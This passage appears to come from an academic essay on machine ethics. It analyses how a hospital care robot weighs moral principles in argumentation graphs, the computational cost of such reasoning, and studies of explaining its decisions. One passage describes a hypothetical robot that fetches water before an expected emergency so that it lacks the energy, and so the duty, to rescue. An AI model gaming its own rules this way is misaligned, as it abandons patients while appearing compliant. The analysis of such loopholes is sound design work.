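In value-based argumentation, the robot, like Hal, doesn't know which situation it is in. Only the argument for answering applies if the patient needs resuscitation, and only the argument for charging applies if the patient wants water. Neither action appears in the acceptable sets for both situations, so neither is justified, even if the chance of a resuscitation is 99.9%. Ranking the values differently wouldn't help, since each situation contains only one argument.

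The designers could instead write an argument based on the risk, that the robot should answer because the patient may be dying. This argument and the one for charging would then attack each other in the same situation. An audience that ranked life above the robot's readiness would have the robot answer whenever the probability that the patient is dying is above zero, just as lexicographic weights did. Value-based argumentation gives the robot either no decision or an extreme one, depending on how the designers word the arguments.

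Hypothetical retrospection gives an answer at every probability. There are four possible outcomes:

| Action and request | Probability | Principle broken | Open to attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, resuscitation | 0.1 | none | no |
| Answer, water | 0.9 | battery | yes |
| Charge, resuscitation | 0.1 | rescue | yes |
| Charge, water | 0.9 | none | no |

The unattacked outcomes give answering a score of 0.1 and charging a score of 0.9, so the robot charges. It would keep charging until the chance of a resuscitation reached one half. Breaking the rescue principle counts no more than breaking the battery principle, because an outcome is either open to attack or not.

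To make the rescue principle more important, the designers could assign the breaches utilities of −2/3 and −1/3. The robot would then answer when the chance of a resuscitation was above 1/3, as in the summed graph with those weights. Kolker and colleagues also allow utilities in separate classes, where any amount of a higher class outweighs everything below it. If abandoning a dying patient belonged to a higher class than running out of power, the robot would answer however small the chance was, a problem that Kolker and colleagues acknowledge. The hospital therefore still has to decide on weights when the arguments are about outcomes.

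### Cancelling a reason and outweighing it

Attacks have a clear advantage over supports when new information cancels a reason. Suppose a nurse tells the robot that the patient only wants water. This report attacks the argument that there may be an emergency. The robot then learns that the nurse was talking about another room, which attacks the report and restores the argument about an emergency. A graph made only of supports cannot show either step. The robot would have to lower and then raise the probability of a resuscitation before building the graph, and the graph would not show why.

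Attacks also prevent some double counting. When the designers split the rule about medicine into two principles, the summed strength of the two outweighed a certain resuscitation. Under a ranking of values, two arguments about medicine attack the argument for resuscitation and both fail, because a life ranks higher. Twenty such arguments would fail too. But this also prevents reasons from adding up when they should. If each attack succeeds or fails separately, the cinema and the restaurant can't together justify the bridge toll unless somebody writes one argument about both.

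The open choices are a more serious problem for a robot that must always do something. If it acts only on what every acceptable set contains, it will often have nothing to do, like the cautious robot that intersected its permitted sets. It could pick a set at random, as in the 2024 design by Baum and colleagues, or use a default like Jiminy's. Either would let it act, but a random choice between answering and charging would leave half of the dying patients without help, and a default is a fixed priority that somebody must choose in advance.

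The care robot could use both kinds of graph. Attacks work well for deciding which reports to believe and which exceptions apply, where one argument often defeats another completely. If the robot accepted the nurse's report, the chance of a resuscitation would fall close to 0. If it rejected the report, the chance would stay at 0.1, and the robot would still need the weights of the principles to choose between answering and charging.

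## How much computation the graph needs

At the patient's door, the robot can build its graph almost instantly, because there are only two cases and one principle applies in each. But a case is a complete description of the world, so every further unknown fact multiplies the number of cases. A request can be for any of 34 tasks, so three requests give 34³ = 39,304 cases, and ten on a larger ward would give about two quadrillion. Speith expects the method to need a lot of time and memory and leaves reducing this to future research.

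### Counting the arguments

Baum and colleagues and Speith both calculate the size of the first layer by multiplying together the numbers of principles that apply in each case. By their own definition they should add these numbers, because the layer has one argument for each pair of a case and a principle that applies in it:

$$|V_1| = \sum_{\omega \in \Omega_\theta} |\Psi^{\omega}|.$$

At the patient's door, the sum gives the correct number of arguments, 1 + 1 = 2, but the product gives 1. If no principle applies in one of the cases, the product is 0, no matter how many arguments the other cases contribute.

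For large problems, the product is far too large. Suppose there are ten unknown facts, each with five possible values, and 20 principles apply in every case. There are then 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 cases and 195,312,500 first-layer arguments, and the product would have more than 12 million digits.

A computer that handled a billion arguments per second would process 195 million in a fifth of a second. Storing them would be harder, since at 100 bytes each they would take up about 20 gigabytes for every decision. The robot could avoid this by storing only its knowledge, probability estimates and principles, and rebuilding the graph when somebody asked for it. But with 20 unknown facts instead of ten, there would be about 1.9 quadrillion arguments, and the same computer would need 22 days for each decision.

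Baum and colleagues point out that there may be fewer cases if some facts depend on each other. The number falls only if the dependence makes some combinations impossible. A fever makes a racing pulse more likely, for example, but a patient can have either without the other, so all four combinations remain. Baum and colleagues also mention that some facts, such as an exact body temperature, have infinitely many possible values, so the robot could never finish listing the cases.

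### A shortcut through the principles

Fortunately, the robot usually doesn't have to list the cases. The moral strength of an option $\phi$ is a sum over cases and, within each case, over the principles that apply and permit $\phi$. Since the order of addition makes no difference, the robot can go through the principles first:

$$\mathit{strength}_{\mathit{overall}}(\mathit{Arg}_{\phi}) = \sum_{\psi} \mathit{relevance}(\psi) \sum_{\substack{\omega \models c_\psi \\ \phi \in \mathit{Perm}_\psi(\omega)}} P(\omega \mid \theta).$$

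If the options are the same in every case and a principle permits the same set of them whenever it applies, the inner sum is the probability that the principle's condition holds if the principle permits $\phi$, and 0 otherwise. This gives the shorter formula for the second layer, in which each principle that permits $\phi$ contributes its relevance times the probability that it applies.

With 20 principles, the robot needs 20 probabilities instead of 195 million arguments. For each probability, it needs to consider only the facts that the principle's condition mentions. If each condition mentions three of the ten unknown facts and the facts are independent, there are at most 5³ = 125 combinations per principle, or 2,500 in total. A fact such as a patient's temperature can also have infinitely many possible values, as long as the robot can estimate the probability that it is above 39 degrees.

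A condition that covers many facts can also be easy to evaluate. Suppose a principle applies if at least one of ten patients needs resuscitation, and each has an independent 3% chance of needing it. The probability that the principle applies is 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%, which takes one line to calculate even though the ward has two quadrillion cases.

In other situations the calculation is hard. A condition could be a long formula that joins many yes-or-no facts with "and", "or" and "not". Finding out whether such a formula can be true is the satisfiability problem, or SAT. It belongs to NP, the class of problems where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. SAT is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Calculating a condition's probability is at least as hard as SAT, because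 if every combination of facts has some chance of being the real one, the probability is above zero exactly when the formula can be true.

The calculation is also harder when the facts depend on each other. If a power failure would endanger every patient on the ward, the robot can calculate each probability twice, once with the failure and once without, and average the two results, weighted by the probability of the failure. But when many facts influence each other in a densely connected network, exact calculation is NP-hard.

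When the options differ between cases, the shortcut must use the probability that the principle both applies and permits the option. Suppose a rescue principle has a 30% chance of applying, and the robot must enter one of three equally likely codes to reach the patient. If only the correct code counts as an option in each case, each code should get the relevance times 0.1, not times 0.3. The same adjustment works for a principle that permits different sets of options in different cases.

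The shortcut also assumes that strengths add up. One alternative to adding was to count only the most important principle that an option breaks in each case. The robot then has to know which principles apply together. Let $q_m$ be the probability that at least one principle of rank $m$ or higher forbids the option, with $q_0 = 0$, and let $r_m$ be the relevance of rank $m$. The expected breach is

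$$\mathit{breach}(\phi) = \sum_{m=1}^{t} r_m \,(q_m - q_{m-1}).$$

Suppose a principle of relevance 2/3 forbids charging with probability 0.1, and an independent one of relevance 1/3 forbids it with probability 0.5. Then $q_1$ is 0.1, $q_2$ is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the breach is 2/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × (0.55 − 0.1) = 0.217. This calculation still doesn't require listing the cases, but each $q_m$ combines the conditions of many principles, so it may be much harder to calculate than the probability of a single condition.

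Once the robot uses the shortcut, computing expected utility may be the slowest part of the decision. The model's definition requires the robot to consider every pair of a present case and a possible resulting state. If there are 9,765,625 of each, the robot has about 95 trillion pairs to consider for each option. Most of these results would be impossible in practice, and engineers have many ways to approximate expected utility, but even a robot without any principles would need such approximations.

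### Looking for conflicts between principles

Designers who use the deontic filter also have to check the liveness axiom, which requires principles of the same rank to share a permitted option in every case. Speith says that the check is NP-complete and that guaranteeing liveness is practically infeasible. Designers who use the graph don't need the check if the robot chooses from all its options, as in the dissertation, because one of them always has the highest total.

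For a single known case there is nothing hard about it. A computer can compare the permitted sets of 20 principles over ten options in about 200 steps. Speith proposes to translate the sets into a formula instead. Each set becomes a list of which options are in it and which are not, and an "or" joins the lists. For two principles that permit only answering and only charging, this gives

$$(a \wedge \neg c) \vee (\neg a \wedge c).$$

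The formula is true if $a$ is true and $c$ is false, although the two principles conflict. Such a formula can always be true, because only one of the lists has to be correct. Replacing "or" with "and" doesn't work either. If one principle permits answering and calling a nurse while another permits charging and calling a nurse, the lists contradict each other, but the robot can still call a nurse.

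The translation also goes in the wrong direction. Translating a problem into SAT shows that it is no harder than SAT, but showing that it is at least as hard requires translating SAT into the problem.

Speith's conclusion is nevertheless close to the truth, because the designers have to check every case that could ever arise. Suppose the robot can give medicine, fetch a nurse or charge, and six principles of equal rank each forbid one option under one condition:

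| Option | Forbidden if |
|---|---|
| Give medicine | the patient is asleep, or the patient is fasting |
| Fetch a nurse | the nurses are changing shifts, or they are dealing with an emergency |
| Charge | the patient is awake, or the charger is overheating |

The robot is stuck if at least one condition in every row holds. So there is a conflict exactly when this formula can be true:

$$(\text{asleep} \vee \text{fasting}) \wedge (\text{shift change} \vee \text{emergency}) \wedge (\neg\text{asleep} \vee \text{overheating}).$$

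It can. If the patient is awake and fasting during a shift change, every option is forbidden.

You can turn any formula of this shape into a set of principles in the same way, by inventing an option for each bracket and a principle for each fact inside it. SAT is NP-complete even for such formulas with three facts per bracket, so a fast method for finding conflicts would solve SAT quickly, even if every principle had a one-word condition. Because a proposed conflict is easy to check, finding one is NP-complete. Confirming that there is no conflict, as liveness requires, is co-NP-complete. A single conflict disproves the guarantee, but nobody knows a comparably short proof that works whenever the guarantee holds.

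The problem is hard only when there are many options. The care robot has two, so a conflict takes only one principle that forbids answering and one that forbids charging. With 20 principles there are at most 100 such pairs. If the conditions are simple lists of facts, the designers only have to check whether both lists in each pair can be true together.

NP-completeness also describes the worst case. Engineers routinely use SAT solvers to check chip designs and software, because formulas from practical problems often have a structure solvers can exploit. Each rank needs its own check, and because there can be many ranks, Speith doubts that modern solvers would be enough. But a hundred ranks take only a hundred times as much work as one, and the checks can run in parallel. The designers can also run them overnight, before the robot enters the ward and again after each change to its rules.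 When a solver finds a conflict, it returns the case that causes the conflict, so the designers know what to fix.

A robot may need to run a solver while it works if its principles are written in deontic logic, because it has to test whether each option's permissibility is consistent with the principle's formula. Speith describes these formulas as an "and" of "or"s in one place and as an "or" of "and"s in another. The definition fits the first description, and testing such formulas can be hard. An "or" of "and"s would be easy to test, since the robot could test each part separately.

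### Deciding which arguments survive

In the graph of Baum, Hermanns and Speith, the robot adds up the numbers in one pass from the first layer to the last, so the only difficulty is that there may be very many numbers. A graph in which arguments attack each other can be much smaller, but working out which arguments to accept may require a search.

The six principles about medicine, nurses and charging show why. In their graph, each fact and its opposite are arguments that attack each other, such as "the patient is asleep" and "the patient is awake". Each of the three options also has an argument that it is open, and the facts that forbid the option attack that argument. All three of these arguments attack a last one, "the robot is stuck". Defending it requires finding a consistent set of facts that defeats all three attackers, which is the same SAT problem as before. Deciding whether an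 argument belongs to at least one preferred extension, one of Dung's largest defensible sets, is therefore NP-complete. Deciding whether it belongs to all of them is believed to be harder still.

The cautious grounded extension takes little computation. Each round of the calculation adds at least one argument or ends the process, so a graph with 100 arguments needs at most 101 rounds. In this example, however, every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty and the calculation ends in the first round without settling the question.

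Most published moral examples are small enough that these differences in computation don't matter. The case of Hal, Carla and the insulin has thirteen arguments, so a computer could test all 2¹³ = 8,192 sets. A system that collected norms from many stakeholders could produce a graph large enough for the differences to matter.

### Judging a whole plan

So far, each principle has judged one option at a time. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, study what it costs to judge a whole sequence of actions. Their planner knows the starting state and the effects of every action, and some events happen by themselves at fixed times. Actions and facts have positive or negative moral values. Given a finished plan, the computer has to decide whether a principle allows it:

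| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | no action in it is bad in itself | proportional to its length |
| Do no harm | no harm at the end would have disappeared if the agent had skipped some of the actions | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | its actions are not bad in themselves, its goals include something good and nothing bad, no harm serves as a means, and the result is good overall | co-NP-complete |
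| Utilitarianism | no other reachable result is better | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimov's first law | no other plan would have avoided any harm that is there at the end | PSPACE-complete |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though it may need an enormous amount of time. It includes all of NP and probably much more.

The principle against causing harm is hard to check because several actions can cause the same harm. Suppose a robot gives a patient two doses of a sedative, each dangerous on its own. Skipping either dose leaves the patient in danger, so neither seems to make a difference. The computer can tell that the robot caused the harm only by checking what happens if both are skipped. In general, it may have to check every combination of skipped actions, and a plan with 30 actions has more than a billion combinations.

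Lindner and colleagues prove the hardness by translating SAT into a plan. Each early action makes one variable true, so choosing which ones to skip sets the variables' values. A later action is supposed to remove a harm if the formula is true, and the last action brings the harm back. The agent could therefore have avoided the harm by skipping the last action, but only if some choice of values makes the formula true. As printed, the later action sets the harm to the value it already has, so no choice of actions removes it. The proof works if that action removes the harm instead.

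Utilitarianism and Asimov's law are harder because the computer has to search plans that nobody has proposed. Asimov's law can also leave the agent with no permissible plan. In the trolley problem, the agent can pull a lever to divert a runaway tram from five people towards one. The law forbids pulling the lever because that causes a death that doing nothing would have avoided, and it forbids doing nothing because that allows five deaths that pulling the lever would have avoided.

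The extra search can rule out a plan that principles needing less computation would allow. The care robot had an incentive to fetch a glass of water before an expected emergency, because it would then have too little energy for a rescue and no duty to attempt one. Suppose it plans to fetch the water and then charge, and the patient will certainly die without resuscitation. Deontology allows the plan because neither action is bad in itself. The principle against causing harm also allows it, because skipping one or both actions wouldn't save the patient. Asimov's law forbids it because a different plan would have saved the patient.

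These results also qualify the estimates for the argumentation graph, which treat finding what a principle permits as a single quick step. That is reasonable if a designer has already written down the permitted set. If the principle were only "permit whatever avoids harm", the robot might have to solve a planning problem for every case before it could draw any edges.

### What the robot can safely leave out

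Besides dropping options with very little moral support, Baum and colleagues suggest considering only the most probable or important possibilities.

Dropping weak options saves little computation, because the robot has to do most of the work of evaluating an option before it can tell that the option is weak. Dropping them can also change the final choice. With utilities of 2 for answering and 0 for charging, the totals at the patient's door were 2.067 for answering and 0.300 for charging. A cutoff of 0.1 would remove answering, whose moral strength is only 0.067, and the robot would leave a patient who has a 10% chance of needing resuscitation, even though answering had a much higher utility.

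Dropping improbable cases saves computation, but emergencies are usually among the first cases dropped. Suppose each of ten patients has an independent 0.1% chance of needing resuscitation, and the robot considers the most probable cases first, stopping once they cover 99% of the total probability. The case in which nobody needs resuscitation has a probability of 0.999¹⁰ = 99.004%. The robot would therefore stop after that case and ignore the other 1,023, where at least one patient needs resuscitation.

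Random sampling has a similar weakness. The robot could draw 10,000 cases according to their probabilities and count how often each condition holds. This would usually give the probability of a common condition to within one percentage point. But if an emergency has a probability of one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that none of the draws will contain it. Two identical robots with the same information could then make different choices. Designers can reduce this problem by sampling emergencies more often than they occur and giving each of those samples less weight.

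The robot can also skip the graph when a top-ranked threshold principle applies, which Speith considers an advantage that objective principles can never match. But the robot has to know the condition's probability to check it against the threshold, and the shortcut uses the same kind of probability. Weighing the principle then takes only one more multiplication. The robot still avoids calculating probabilities for the lower ranks, but that takes much less work than building the whole graph.

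If the shortcut isn't available, the robot can still tell when it is safe to stop listing cases. Let $\delta$ be the total probability of the cases it hasn't considered and $R$ the sum of the relevances of all its principles. Together, those cases can add at most $\delta R$ to the strength of any option, so if the leading option is ahead by more than $\delta R$, they can't change which option is morally strongest.

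Suppose the robot at the patient's door has considered only low-priority tasks, with a total probability of 0.95, and the battery principle applies to all of them. If the relevance is 2/3 for rescue and 1/3 for the battery, charging has a strength of 0.317. The remaining cases could add at most 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 to answering, so the robot can stop. If the relevances are 19 and 1, charging has a strength of 0.95, but the remaining cases could add up to 0.05 × 20 = 1 to answering, so the robot has to continue. Raising the relevance of rescue therefore lowers the total probability of the cases the robot can leave out.

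If the final choice also depends on usefulness, the lead must include the expected utilities, and the robot must multiply the limit by its exchange rate for moral strength. With lexicographic weights, no positive limit is small enough, because any chance of a top-ranked principle applying can decide the choice. If the top-ranked strengths are tied so far, the robot can stop only once it has established that none of the remaining cases would break the tie. Checking this can again require solving SAT.

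## What the graph can explain about a decision

The robot can often choose an option without listing every argument in the graph, but someone may still ask why it left. Baum and colleagues call the explanation a byproduct of the decision, because the stored graph contains the arguments that produced the choice. They want the explanation to be what the philosopher Donald Davidson called a rationalisation, which gives the reasons for which somebody acted.

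In everyday language, a rationalisation is an excuse that somebody thinks up afterwards. Baum and colleagues see a danger of this if an opaque, machine-learned system makes the decision, because somebody could construct a graph that fits the system's behaviour but might not contain its real reasons. Speith gives the example of Immanuel Kant's merchant, who charges honest prices only because he fears for his reputation. The explanation "He is honest because honesty is a duty" fits every sale just as well, but it would lead us to expect, wrongly, that he would stay honest on a day when nobody would find out.

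Speith assumes that the stored graph is the one that led to the decision. If the robot uses the pseudocode instead, somebody has to reconstruct the graph. Reconstructing it is much less worrying than guessing why an opaque system produced a decision, because the same probabilities, principles, weights and utilities always produce the same graph.

### Why the robot charged

At the patient's door, the stored numbers support this explanation:

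> The robot charged because there was a 90% chance that the patient wanted water, in which case its battery principle permits only charging. This gave charging a moral strength of 0.300. There was a 10% chance that the patient needed resuscitation, in which case its rescue principle permits only answering. This gave answering a moral strength of 0.067, even though the rescue principle counts twice as much as the battery principle. Charging was also more useful for the robot's job, scoring 0.5 compared with 0.2 for answering. The totals were 0.800 for charging and 0.267 for answering.

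The patient's family would probably ask the narrower question of why the robot didn't answer the request. A contrastive explanation compares what the robot did with the alternative the questioner has in mind. Here, charging scored 0.533 higher than answering, with 0.233 of the difference coming from the moral reasons and 0.300 from usefulness.

In the graph, a patient's allergy to penicillin oddly supports tidying a cupboard, so a full explanation of why the robot tidied would have to mention the allergy. An explanation of why it tidied instead of charging would not need to, because the penicillin principle permits both actions and adds the same amount to each.

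The family might also ask what would have made the robot stay. This table changes one number at a time:

| Number | Value at the door | The robot answers if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a resuscitation | 0.1 | above 0.633 |
| Relevance of the rescue principle | 2/3 | above 6 |
| Relevance of the battery principle | 1/3 | no possible value |
| Utility of answering minus utility of charging | −0.3 | above 0.233 |

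Even without the battery principle, charging would have won by 0.5 to 0.267. Charging was ahead both morally and in usefulness, and either lead would have been enough on its own. An explanation that mentioned only the battery principle would be true but would wrongly suggest that the robot would have stayed without that principle.

The first row assumes that the utilities don't change with the probability, but they may. Suppose answering has a utility of 2 if the patient needs resuscitation and 0 if the patient wants water. Its expected utility is then 0.2 at the door, as before, but it rises with the chance of a resuscitation. If charging stays at 0.5, the robot would answer whenever that chance is above 28%, not 63%. The graph contains only the final figure of 0.2, so the robot also needs its utility function to answer the family correctly.

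### Comprehensibility, fidelity and assessability

Speith judges methods of explanation by three criteria. An explanation is comprehensible if the people it is meant for can understand it. It has fidelity if it matches what happened in the system. It is assessable if people can use it to check whether the system has some property they care about, such as fairness. Speith compares nine existing methods, most of them for image classifiers, and finds that only TCAV meets all three criteria. TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by a person, such as gender, affects a neural network's classification. Speith argues that the argumentation graph can in principle meet all three too.

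Speith's sample explanation concerns a robot that enters a room, notices that the patient needs resuscitation, and leaves to recharge. An expert consults the stored graphs and reports that the battery would almost certainly not have lasted through a resuscitation, while the robot was certain to reach the charger. The robot's duty to resuscitate ranks above its duty not to run out of power, but the robot concluded overall that it should recharge. Speith thinks that people who heard this explanation could justifiably trust the robot.

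With the two principles that Speith gives the robot elsewhere, however, the graph could not contain this second duty. The battery principle covers only low-priority tasks, and the robot already knows that this task is a resuscitation. The graph would contain at most a weak reason to answer and no moral reason to charge, so the robot must have chosen based on usefulness. Speith may have had other principles in mind, but the example shows how turning a graph into prose can introduce a mistake, in this case by presenting a choice based on usefulness as a matter of duty.

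The graph needs this translation because, as Speith concedes, most people could not understand it. Speith proposes replacing a complicated explanation with a simpler one, a method called mapping that is adapted from work by Erasmus and colleagues. The robot could store the motivation for each principle in versions for different audiences. After a resuscitation, it would give the doctor the patient's cardiac status and the number of the relevant regulation, and tell the patient, "You had a heart attack." Speith leaves the details of mapping to future research.

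Simplifying an explanation makes it somewhat less faithful, and Speith defends this by comparing it to Galileo's law of falling bodies. The law treats gravitational acceleration as constant, which is strictly false but close enough near the ground. The comparison is helpful, but physicists can calculate the law's error at any height, and nobody has a similar test for summaries of a graph.

It is better for a summary to group arguments than to drop them. If a summary could leave out any argument whose removal would not change the choice, it could leave out every reason for the rejected option, since removing those never changes the choice. The robot could then leave a patient who might be dying and never mention the resuscitation. Grouping can still make the summary short. If the request could be for any of the 34 tasks, the first layer could have as many as 31 arguments, 28 of which would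 apply the battery principle to different low-priority tasks. Adding up the arguments by principle leaves two lines with the same totals.

On assessability, Speith points out that engineers can change the robot's knowledge or principles in a simulation and see what it would have done, whereas people can usually only guess how another person would have acted. This is an advantage, and the hospital could use such simulations to check the table of reversals. But they show only what the robot does with its weights, and the hospital may have no good reason for those weights. If the family asks why saving a life counts only twice as much as saving a battery, the stored motivations don't help, because they explain why a principle exists, not how much it weighs. The 2/3 comes from a formula that Speith offers only as an example. If the staff had instead set the weights by judging cases, the hospital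 could at least cite their verdicts.

Machine learning widens the gap. Speith expects a robot's moral behaviour to remain explainable if its utilities are learned, but thinks that learned principles would severely undermine the explanations because nobody could say what motivated the principles. Learned utilities seem an almost equally serious problem. More than half of charging's lead at the door came from usefulness (0.5 against 0.2), and if a neural network had produced those figures, the explanation would stop there. Speith suggests using existing methods to explain the learned parts. One is LIME, which fits a simple model to a system's behaviour around a single decision, but it gets the lowest mark for fidelity in Speith's own comparison.

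Designers may also be tempted to make such explanations more plausible than they should be. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, generated short arguments for a program's diagnoses of patients who had lost consciousness. One type of argument cited the two features that LIME ranked as most important. If medical experts had not listed one of these features as relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced it with a lower-ranked feature that the experts had listed. A doctor would find the resulting argument more sensible, but it could hide that the program had relied on an irrelevant feature.

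### What users learn from explanations

Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, tested explanations of moral judgments. Their system plans sequences of actions. The user chooses an ethical principle and asks "why A rather than B?", and the system looks for a plan that includes B and satisfies the principle. If there isn't one, it drops the principle, finds a plan with B and reports why that plan is impermissible. In the trolley problem, for example, it can explain that pulling the lever is impermissible under a do-no-harm principle because it causes one person's death, while doing nothing is permissible because it does not cause the five deaths.

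Like the table of reversals, the method distinguishes the reasons that are enough for a verdict from the changes needed to reverse it. If a plan contains two actions that are bad in themselves, either one is enough to make the plan impermissible, but the robot must avoid both to make it permissible. These principles have no weights, however, so an explanation never has to cover why one reason counts more than another.

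Krarup and colleagues recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245. Each person read a robot's judgment of the trolley problem, with an explanation based on deontology, utilitarianism or the do-no-harm principle. Three of the six versions of the explanation were contrastive. The participants then predicted how the robot would judge pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. Those who had read a utilitarian explanation thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing him.

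This is good evidence that people used the reasons. The non-contrastive deontological and utilitarian versions both stated that the man may pull the lever, and differed only in the reason they gave. If people had read only the verdict, they would have had no basis for making different predictions. The contrastive versions had somewhat larger effects, but the difference was not statistically significant. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may make the comparison themselves.

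*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) found a clearer benefit in contrastive explanations, which can be shorter than full ones. BDI agents choose actions based on their beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, an agent gets its own staff card to fetch coffee from the kitchen. A full explanation of why it got the card has six parts. An explanation of why it didn't take a colleague's card instead has only two, which are that it had its own card and preferred to use it. In 1,000 randomly generated problems, the typical length of contrastive explanations stayed roughly the same as full explanations grew beyond ten parts.

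Winikoff also analysed the responses of 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. But neither kind led to significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read none. A hospital should not necessarily try to avoid this. If the robot has left a patient who may be dying, people may have good reason to be less confident after reading the explanation.

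How the robot describes a reversal may matter too. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared four conditions: no explanation, scores for the importance of each feature, one example of a change that would alter the result, and a range of such changes. Compared with no explanation, only the range improved both people's understanding and the trust they showed in their decisions. This suggests that the care robot should tell the family it would have stayed if the chance had been anywhere above 63%, with the utilities fixed, and not only that it would have stayed at 70%.

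Speith also suggests presenting the same explanation in different formats, such as text or pictures, since this does not reduce fidelity. The evidence that it helps is weak. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study of 213 people, explanations increased trust, but their format (visual, rules or ordinary language) made no significant difference.

The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations based on rules or examples often made people rely more on a system's predictions, even wrong ones. The care robot's explanations cite rules, so they might also make people trust the robot more when it is wrong.

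None of these studies tests whether people understand a moral decision better when the explanation comes from an argumentation graph. Krarup and colleagues studied moral judgments without such a graph. Liedeker and colleagues studied explanations in the form of arguments, but their eight physicians judged diagnoses in ten real cases. A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers could show nurses several of the robot's decisions with different explanations and ask them to predict what the robot will do next.

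### Disputing the weights

Someone who understands the decision may still think it was wrong. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) studies how to change the weights on a graph's edges so that an argument reaches the strength a user wants. In the paper's example, a film scores 0.827 based on arguments about its acting, themes and writing, but the user thinks it deserves 0.3.

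Their method first calculates how sensitive the score is to each weight. The weight that connects acting to the film's score has the largest effect, at 0.024, while the effect of the weight on the criticism of the writing is −0.003. The program then changes all the weights slightly to move the score toward the target, recalculates, and repeats until the score is within 0.01 of the target. Yin and colleagues tested this on random graphs with 10 to 100 arguments, using 100 graphs of each size and three rules for calculating strength. The program always reached the target, in less than 1.5 seconds on average, but the researchers had ensured that every target was reachable by setting it halfway between the lowest and highest possible scores. The tests did not involve users or moral decisions.

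The same idea can be applied to the robot. If $r$ is the relevance of the rescue principle and $b$ that of the battery principle, answering leads charging at the door by

$$0.1r - 0.9b - 0.3.$$

With the present weights, this is −0.533. The lead is nine times as sensitive to the battery principle as to the rescue principle, so a program like this would mainly lower the weight of the battery principle. But the family probably objects that the robot gives too little weight to saving lives, so the most efficient change to the numbers may have little to do with the reason for their objection.

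Yin and colleagues keep every weight between 0 and 1. The weights most favorable to answering are then $r = 1$ and $b = 0$, and answering still loses by 0.2. No weights in that range would make the robot stay, so the family would have to dispute the probabilities or the utilities.

The strength on an edge of the robot's graph also combines a probability with the weight of a principle, and different people should dispute each. The 0.067 for answering may be too low because the patient was more likely to need resuscitation than the robot estimated, or because the rescue principle should count for more. A nurse could challenge the probability with the ward's records. The weight is for the hospital to decide, and changing it affects every case in which the principle applies, as well as every other principle of the same rank. Yin and colleagues' method adjusts each edge separately, so it would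 have to make these weights change together.

Before adopting a new weight, the hospital could recalculate last month's stored decisions with it and see which patients the robot would have treated differently.
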